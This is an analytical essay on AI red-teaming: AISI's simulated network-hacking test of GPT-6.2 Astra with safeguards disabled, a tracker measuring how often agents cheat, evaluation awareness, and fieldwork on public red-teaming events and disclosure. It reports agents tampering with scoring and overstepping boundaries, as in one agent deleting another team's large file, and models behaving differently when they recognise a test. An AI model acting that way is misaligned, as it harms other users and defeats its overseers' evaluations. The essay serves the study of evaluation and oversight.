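On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The models did the hacking, so a success is a sign of dangerous ability rather than of a weak safeguard. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the network with a security company and left no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

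Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack by a member of the public. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and an error in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI also used a pre-release version of the model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use.

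The headlines varied in how much of this they included. Benchmark.pl's *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026) said that ChatGPT had broken British security in five hours, after experts had spent months building it. ChatGPT is the public product, with its safeguards on, and the "British security" was a simulation. Five hours was also the fastest of the 12 runs; the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Constantin's headline correctly names the model and calls the event a test, but it also uses the fastest time and leaves the median and the missing safeguards to the article. Kovacs's headline, *UK’s Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn’t Survive Its First Round* (2026), avoids the mistake by describing only the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) answers "Yes, in a test setting" and lists the conditions in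 its first paragraph.

Switching off the safeguards was reasonable because AISI wanted to know what the model could do, and someone who steals a model or finds a reliable jailbreak will not face the safeguards either. The model's 12 successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence of its ability. If the runs were independent, the true success rate under those conditions is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is convincing if both models had the same head start.

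The public version's behavior is much harder to predict. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had a 91.5% refusal rate on the company's own hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody can combine that figure with the 12 successes to get the probability that the public version would succeed. Breaking into a network takes many steps, and a refusal at any step might end the attempt, but a single jailbreak that always works would get an attacker past every refusal. A direct test would run the public version, with its safeguards on, against a network with people defending it.

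### Which version was tested

A public result can also concern a model that people cannot download. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, but released a different version. LMArena ranks popularity, not safety, but the same substitution would be harder to notice in a safety test. Few users would ever discover that a safeguard was weaker than the one in the report, whereas voters can try the released model and find it disappointing.

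Sometimes the developer explains the change, as Anthropic did when it retrained its filters between the experts' test and the public one. Readers still have to track which result belongs to which version, and labels such as "OpenAI's models" or "Google's models" make this harder. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched its public tracker, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to finish the job. One agent, asked to free some disk space, deleted a large file that another team was using.

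Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, the highest rate Faisal reports. Gray Swan gives a rate of 8.0% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, so Faisal's headline is true of the top of the table. But Neon's rate is far closer to Astra's than to Flash's. A company that rejected Neon because of Flash's result would be relying on a test of a different model. The tracker doesn't show why the two Google models differ, which could be due to size, training or the newer generation.

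Even the deployed version may behave differently from one account to another. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers high-risk, so the same request for help with hacking may get an answer on one account and a refusal on another. Contest organisers who give participants special accounts, as they often must to allow attacks at all, should find out which boundary applies to those accounts.

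### What a report must disclose

To make a similarity judgement, a reader needs to know the conditions on both sides, in the test and in use. For a public red-teaming event, the organisers should report at least:

- the exact version of the model, the dates of the test and any difference from the released version
- which safeguards were on, and whether anyone was monitoring the system or could intervene
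- the tools and access that the model had, including any that it got by mistake
- the instructions to the attackers, and what the model's own instructions told it about its task, its limits and its targets
- the time, money and number of tries allowed, and how many runs ended early
- how often the model's reasoning mentioned a test, and how the organisers checked
- every fault they found in the set-up, with the results it affected.

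The last item would have helped at GRT-2, where a mistake in the connection between OLMo and its filter let through jailbreaks that the intended system might have stopped. If organisers find such a fault and can separate the affected attempts, they should publish the results with and without them.

Publishing detailed instructions for attackers can help real ones, so Feffer and colleagues suggest describing sensitive instructions by their 13 properties instead of printing them, for instance by saying that they were long, named one specific harm and included examples. Future models may also learn published test questions from their training data and recognise them later, so Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private. Neither risk justifies withholding the model's version or the state of its safeguards, because these details give an attacker little help.

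Organisers can also measure how a test condition changes the result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* recommends rewriting test questions in the style of ordinary use and reporting how the results change. Suppose the invented bank's chatbot reveals a balance in 1% of attempts when the request looks like a test, and in 3% when the same request looks like a customer's message. The bank would then know that its test understated the problem by a factor of about three for that kind of request. A press release that gave only the 1% figure would report the test result accurately but badly mislead readers about how often the chatbot reveals balances in ordinary use.

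## Who frames the event, sees the data and interprets the result

The bank in the last example could publish the 1% figure and leave out the 3% because it ran the test and kept the records. People who run real events have the same advantage. They choose which failures count, control who sees the transcripts and usually write the first account of the results. Sociologists and computer scientists have studied how organisers and developers use this advantage, mostly by attending events, interviewing people and reading what companies publish.

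### Fieldwork at three events

Much of the fieldwork comes from Data & Society, a research institute, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a nonprofit that helps communities find and manage flaws in AI systems. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and visits to three events. The researchers attended the 2023 challenge at DEF CON. In January 2024 they watched election officials and other experts check how five language models answered questions about elections. In February they went to Greenwood, a district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, for a "purple-teaming" event, where participants both attacked a model and tried it on practical tasks such as planning a business launch.

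The researchers recruited interviewees through their own contacts and those people's referrals, so the sample does not represent the whole field, as they acknowledge. Only six of the 26 had taken part in the events, three of them community college students. The rest were mostly professionals from companies, universities and government. The interviews are therefore better evidence about the people who design and run red teaming than about the thousands who attend. ARVA had helped to host the DEF CON event, and it thanks Rumman Chowdhury, one of that event's organisers, for help with a grant application. These ties gave the researchers good access and perhaps a reason to think such events worthwhile, although they report plenty of criticism.

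Many complaints concerned what happens after a test. David, a university researcher (most interviewees appear under pseudonyms), had taken part in a red-teaming exercise where the developers said they might use his group's prompts to update their filters and seemed open to changing their content policy. He could not tell whether they had done either. Singh and colleagues found that organisations rarely told outside testers what they had done about the problems the testers reported. Will Pearce, a security specialist who appears under his real name, called such exercises "kind of a waste of time" when developers have no process for acting on the results.

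A developer may say nothing about a finding without having ignored it. Jasmine, who trains models at a company, explained that the people who know how to reduce a harm work early in development, while those with the power to reduce it work much later, often at a customer's firm. A fix may therefore come months later in someone else's software, where the tester who found the flaw will never see it.

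Confidentiality agreements also kept companies from getting information they were paying for. Companies ask contracted testers to sign these agreements before sharing unfinished models, and people in the field broadly accept the need for this. But testers who noticed a safety problem often didn't tell the company, because they feared that discussing it would bar them from writing about it publicly under the agreement.

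### Whose values define a failure

Someone has to decide what a failure is before anyone can count failures. Emily, who works on AI safety in industry, described a failure as a case where a person would say "this shouldn't have happened". People often disagree about which cases qualify. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "consentive" risks, such as leaking private data, which people agree are harmful, from "dissentive" risks, such as hate speech, whose definition or seriousness people dispute. Of the 104 research papers Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed, 69 dealt only with disputed risks and 19 only with agreed ones. They think researchers have spent too much effort on outputs that might be acceptable in some contexts.

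But public events have most to offer on disputed harms, as Singapore's challenge showed when people with local knowledge recognised regional stereotypes. This is a good reason to invite the public, as long as they get some say in defining those harms.

Organisers can give testers a list of harms or let them choose their own, and either choice shapes the results. Paras, who works on responsible AI at a company, found that lists helped ensure testers covered known problems, but he noticed that testers kept going back to the list even when organisers encouraged them to look further. Pravin, who does similar work, objected that making crowdworkers follow a distant company's idea of right and wrong "erases their own values". Anthropic avoided this in an early exercise by letting crowdworkers decide for themselves what was harmful. But they earned more by finishing more tasks, and some reused one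 insulting request, changing a word at a time.

Whether a red team counts a fix as an improvement can depend on which faults it is looking for. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races. The usual explanation is that Google had been adding words about diversity to users' requests so that pictures of chief executives, for example, would not all show white men. A red team looking for stereotypes would have recorded the change as an improvement, while one looking for historical mistakes would have recorded a failure.

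Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, argue that AI companies risk repeating a mistake made by social media companies. Early employees of those companies removed posts largely according to whether the posts made them feel bad, and they often underestimated harms to women, ethnic minorities and other people unlike themselves. AI companies readily admit that their models will produce harmful content, but they much more rarely explain how they decided what was harmful.

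The comparison is persuasive about the danger, but the essay does not measure how far any company's definitions differ from the public's. Some developers have also published their rules, including OpenAI, whose Model Spec of May 2024 pairs rules for its models with examples of good and bad answers. OpenAI still writes the rules, but outsiders can quote a rule to the company and dispute it.

People in the field also disagree about who is qualified to judge. Zhì, an adviser on AI risk, complained that companies recruit untrained people for work that requires knowledge of testing. Grace, who studies how to audit algorithms, thought that specialists like her were less representative of the people who would use the tools. An example from DEF CON supports Grace's view. A community college student asked a model about her small home town in India and got an answer with nothing specific to the place,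 which a security expert could easily have mistaken for a good one. Zhì's objection is stronger when an event tests whether a model can withstand a determined attacker, because an untrained group's failure to break the model is weak evidence that it can.

### Who does the work, and on what terms

The terms on which people test a model affect what they can say about it. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees usually have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse an assignment or raise concerns in public. Outside experts sometimes work without pay, in return for prestige, job prospects or free use of a model. Contractors and crowdworkers have less protection, particularly when a company hires them through a vendor in another country. Volunteers at public events can speak more freely, but they need the companies' permission to reach the models, and their findings lead to changes only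 if the companies choose to act.

The work can also be distressing. Moderators who remove violent and abusive posts have developed post-traumatic stress disorder, and some have sued their employers. Red teamers may have to come up with similar material as well as read it, for instance by playing the part of a harasser or a trafficker. Gillespie and colleagues warn of "moral injury", the distress of having acted against one's own moral code. Few researchers have studied this in red teamers, so the warning is based mainly on moderators' experience. That comparison fits people who attack models for a living better than it fits volunteers, who spend 50 minutes at a laptop and face far less exposure than someone who moderates every day.

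Organisers of the DEF CON event had therapists on call, but nobody used them. Gillespie and colleagues object to treating this as a sign that the event was safe, since people may feel ashamed to ask for help or may not know that it is available. Use of the therapists was therefore a poor measure of whether the event harmed anyone.

### The charge of security theatre

Security theatre means precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues raised this criticism of AI red teaming after reviewing six exercises and research papers on it. Four companies ran five of the exercises, on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The sixth was the 2023 challenge at DEF CON. The researchers also read the comments that companies, academics and others sent to NIST when it asked for advice on red teaming.

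Every exercise found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and released the full set of attacks, 38,961 in total, in only one of those. They often left out how they fixed the problems, and none gave the full cost. Conditions varied widely. Crowdworkers and DEF CON participants had 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the companies tested for six or seven months before release. In their comments to NIST, even companies with experience of red teaming asked for clearer guidance.

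The argument is that, without such rules, a developer can run a red-teaming exercise without saying beforehand which harm it is looking for, how much of it would be acceptable or what it will do if testers find more. Any result is then compatible with releasing the model. If the developer also keeps the repairs secret, the public learns only that red teaming took place, and the exercise serves as a stamp of approval.

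The charge of "security theater" is narrower than it sounds. Feffer and colleagues direct it at people who present red teaming as an answer to every risk, and they accept that companies may do effective work in private. They also note that in each of the six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, which makes it hard to argue that red teaming is only for show.

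Their finding that no exercise stopped a release is also weaker than it looks. A developer that repairs a flaw and then releases the model has acted on the test. The six cases were found through published reports and news stories, so they cannot show how often companies quietly delayed or dropped a product. The DEF CON event tested models the public was already using, so it could not have stopped their release. All six cases date from 2023 or earlier, and some developers have since said more, as Anthropic did after its 2025 challenge.

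The missing information about repairs is more damaging, because without it outsiders cannot tell a developer that fixed its model from one that only announced a test. Feffer and colleagues found that developers' public responses to research on jailbreaks were generally muted and most reported weaknesses persisted. In one exception, researchers told OpenAI that they could make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data, and published their paper 90 days later. OpenAI made such attacks less likely to work and changed its terms of use to forbid them, but only after the paper was published. The timing suggests that publication put pressure on the company, although OpenAI may already have been preparing the repair.

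Feffer and colleagues propose questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. Organisers would name the threshold of acceptable risk in advance, and later say who is responsible for any repairs and how anyone will know whether they worked. An organiser who answered these questions publicly would be hard to accuse of theatre, even if the test were small.

### What the public gets from taking part

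Defenders of public events reply that people benefit from learning about AI even if the model stays the same. Gavin, a security specialist, said participants discover they can make a model say anything and begin to wonder whether they should trust it. Some students at DEF CON planned to start AI projects with their professors when they returned to college. Amari, another student, enjoyed being among people who knew so much and wanted more of the Black community to hear about such events, because children elsewhere were already using chatbots at age eight.

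Public events can also reveal harms that professional testers overlook. At Greenwood, a model failed to answer a participant's questions about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighbourhood in Georgia that now lies under a reservoir. The Adversarial Nibbler challenge, which began in July 2023, asked the public for innocent-looking requests that led image generators to produce harmful pictures. Testers who only imitate attackers would have had little reason to try some of these requests. Ordinary requests for pictures of people eating certain foods produced racist stereotypes, and requests for beach scenes produced nudity.

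These examples are good evidence that a wider group notices different things. The evidence about education is weaker, since it comes from a few interviews rather than tests of what participants knew before and afterwards. Gavin's lesson could also mislead, because making a chatbot talk nonsense by attacking it teaches little about how often it misleads people who ask sincere questions. A participant at Greenwood thought most people there were beginners and the event gave them too much at once, like giving "caviar to a baby". Zuri, a student at DEF CON, liked the idea of shifting power towards the public but suspected that the companies were "just harvesting data".

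A public red-teaming event can teach its participants a great deal and still give everyone else a false impression of how safe the model is, so its educational value does not rebut the criticism that it is theatre.

The same research project produced the idea of "experimental publics", temporary groups that form around an organised exercise in judging a technology while its risks are uncertain and people dispute who is qualified to judge them. The idea draws on an American debate of the 1920s. The journalist Walter Lippmann thought modern life too complicated for ordinary citizens to follow and wanted experts to manage it. The philosopher John Dewey answered that experts cannot govern well unless citizens can make their needs known. He thought a public forms when people who share a problem organise to deal with it.

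A public red-teaming event can give developers data for improving a model, drawn from participants' reactions. It can also let participants discuss what they want from AI and who should control it. Adversarial Nibbler mainly produced data, the Greenwood event mainly produced discussion, and DEF CON produced some of each. The value of discussion helps explain why an event can be worth holding even when its statistics are nearly useless.

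It is less clear that these groups are publics in Dewey's sense. Dewey's publics organise themselves, but other people invited these participants, chose the models and, at DEF CON, wrote the tasks. Participants could criticise systems that companies had already built but had no say in whether or how to build them. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of unequal power and compare it to the report buttons on social media, which reduce a complaint to a category the company chose.

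They suggest paying more attention to harm in everyday life and propose a "reasonable expectation of safety", modelled on the legal idea of a reasonable expectation of privacy. It depends on whether a person expected to be safe, for example because they used the system as its rules allow, and whether society considers that expectation reasonable.

One of their examples is Jake Moffatt, who booked flights with Air Canada in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the bereavement fare afterwards. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal did not need an attack success rate to reach this decision,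 and the company did not get to decide whether the answer counted as a failure. But a tribunal acts only after somebody has been harmed, which would be too late for the gravest dangers.

### Who holds the records

The full analysis of the August 2023 DEF CON event became public only in 2024, when the organizers, Humane Intelligence, SeedAI and AI Village, published it with help from staff of Google and Cohere. Google had supplied one of the models, so a company whose product was attacked helped interpret the attacks. This does not make the analysis unreliable. Its caveat that the companies had supplied very different kinds of system weakens flattering conclusions as much as damaging ones.

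Humane Intelligence also put conversations from the event online for anyone to use. The version that Singh and colleagues cite is dated 7 June 2024. Outsiders could read an exchange and decide whether they agreed with the judges. Humane Intelligence later used the data to set up a bounty programme. But the data left out the companies' names, so outsiders could not find out whose model had failed.

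Proof News, a news organisation, ran the January 2024 election test with a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre. Their software showed five models' answers to the same question side by side, and the testers rated each answer for bias, accuracy, completeness and harmfulness. Proof News published an account of its methods on 27 February. Journalists and academics who test models that are already public do not need a developer's approval to publish, but they usually lack inside knowledge, such as how the developer trained the model or what safeguards surround it.

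Researchers who test models in good faith but without permission may also take a legal risk. When Singh and colleagues wrote, American law did not protect them, and a company could suspend their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of service. A developer can reduce this risk by promising in advance not to punish such testing, but if the promise covers only approved researchers, the developer decides who can test its models safely.

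Singh and colleagues distinguish three disclosure arrangements. Under full disclosure, testers can publish the problems, the fixes and the data without the developer's approval, immediately or after a fixed period. Under selective disclosure, they can publish only what the developer approves. Under nondisclosure, which OpenAI requires of participants in its biology bounties, the results stay private.

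Emily wanted companies to publish everything that was safe to publish. One objection is that attackers read reports too. Another is that organisations may arrange easier tests if they have to publish the results. Some have switched off vulnerable machines before a security test to avoid embarrassment, and a developer that must publish every failure might test less often or ask simpler questions. Organisations can therefore be more honest in their testing when the results stay secret, but outsiders then can't confirm that they were.

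Security researchers handle this conflict through coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the developer first, allows time for a repair and then publishes. This works well for a dangerous jailbreak if the developer cannot keep extending the deadline. It works less well when the harm is disputed, because a developer that does not accept that its model is biased will see nothing to repair.

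The specific terms of a contract matter as much as its general promise of independence. A developer that can delay publication has time to protect users. One that can remove passages can keep a working attack out of print, but it can also cut findings that embarrass it. If the developer can veto publication, the published record is almost worthless as evidence of safety, because readers cannot tell how many bad results are missing. Testers should at least be free to say that the developer removed something and roughly what kind of information it was. Feffer and colleagues similarly ask organisers to justify anything they withhold or delay.

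Government involvement does not guarantee a complete record either. NIST published the scores from its 2024 pilot, but the team's report on the exercise that followed was apparently never published.

### How governments and reporters used the events

The White House announced in May 2023, three months before the DEF CON event, that leading developers would take part. The announcement was in a fact sheet on new actions to protect "Americans' Rights and Safety". On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that mentioned red teaming eight times. The order required developers of the riskiest models to share their safety test results with the government and directed NIST to write standards for the testing.

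Biden signed the order before the organisers had published their full analysis. Officials may have heard early findings, but the detailed evidence of what failed and how often came too late to shape the policy. The event was more useful to the government as a sign that companies would submit to outside testing. This was worth demonstrating, since the companies could have refused, but it did not depend on how the models performed.

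Gillespie and colleagues note that the government has since rescinded the order, and they expect companies to have less reason to advertise their safety work in a changed political climate. The European Union's AI Act, which the Council adopted on 21 May 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to disclose the measures they have taken for adversarial testing. A legal duty like this is more likely to outlast a change in political mood than an invitation to a convention is, but it leaves open how good the testing has to be.

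Reporters have a different reason to misread the results. Paras thought red teaming gets so much attention because anyone can understand a bad answer on a screen, while it is very hard to explain why the model produced it. A single transcript therefore makes a better story than a rate with its margin of error. Paras added that a company cannot base a policy on one example. Its staff have to look for similar cases, decide whether they form a pattern and measure how serious it is, which usually takes longer than the story stays in the news.

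### Does the certainty trough fit?

Some of the evidence about AI red teaming fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which committed users trust a measurement more than its makers or opponents do. Paras compared red teaming to a rapid test for Covid-19, where a positive result probably means you are infected but a negative one does not mean you are well. He said nobody used red teaming to prove that a system was safe. Officials, who were further from the work, made it a central part of their policy. Many security professionals, whose own methods compete with AI red teaming for money and prestige, denied that it was red teaming at all.

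Other evidence does not fit the trough. Although Pearce and Zhì knew the work well, they were among the harshest critics in the interviews. Their doubts may come from professional rivalry, as the trough would suggest, or from knowing how testing is done elsewhere. The officials' confidence is also inferred from what they did. Biden's order defined red teaming as an effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, which is accurate and does not imply that a model is safe if testers find none.

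A person can also value a test highly and distrust its results. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey of people at companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, in which 98% agreed that such companies should commission outside red teams before releasing powerful models. Someone who shares Paras's doubts about a negative result could easily have been among that 98%. To test the trough fairly, researchers would ask engineers, officials and critics the same narrow question about one event, such as how likely a second group of attackers would be to break the same model, and then have a second group attack it to see who was right.
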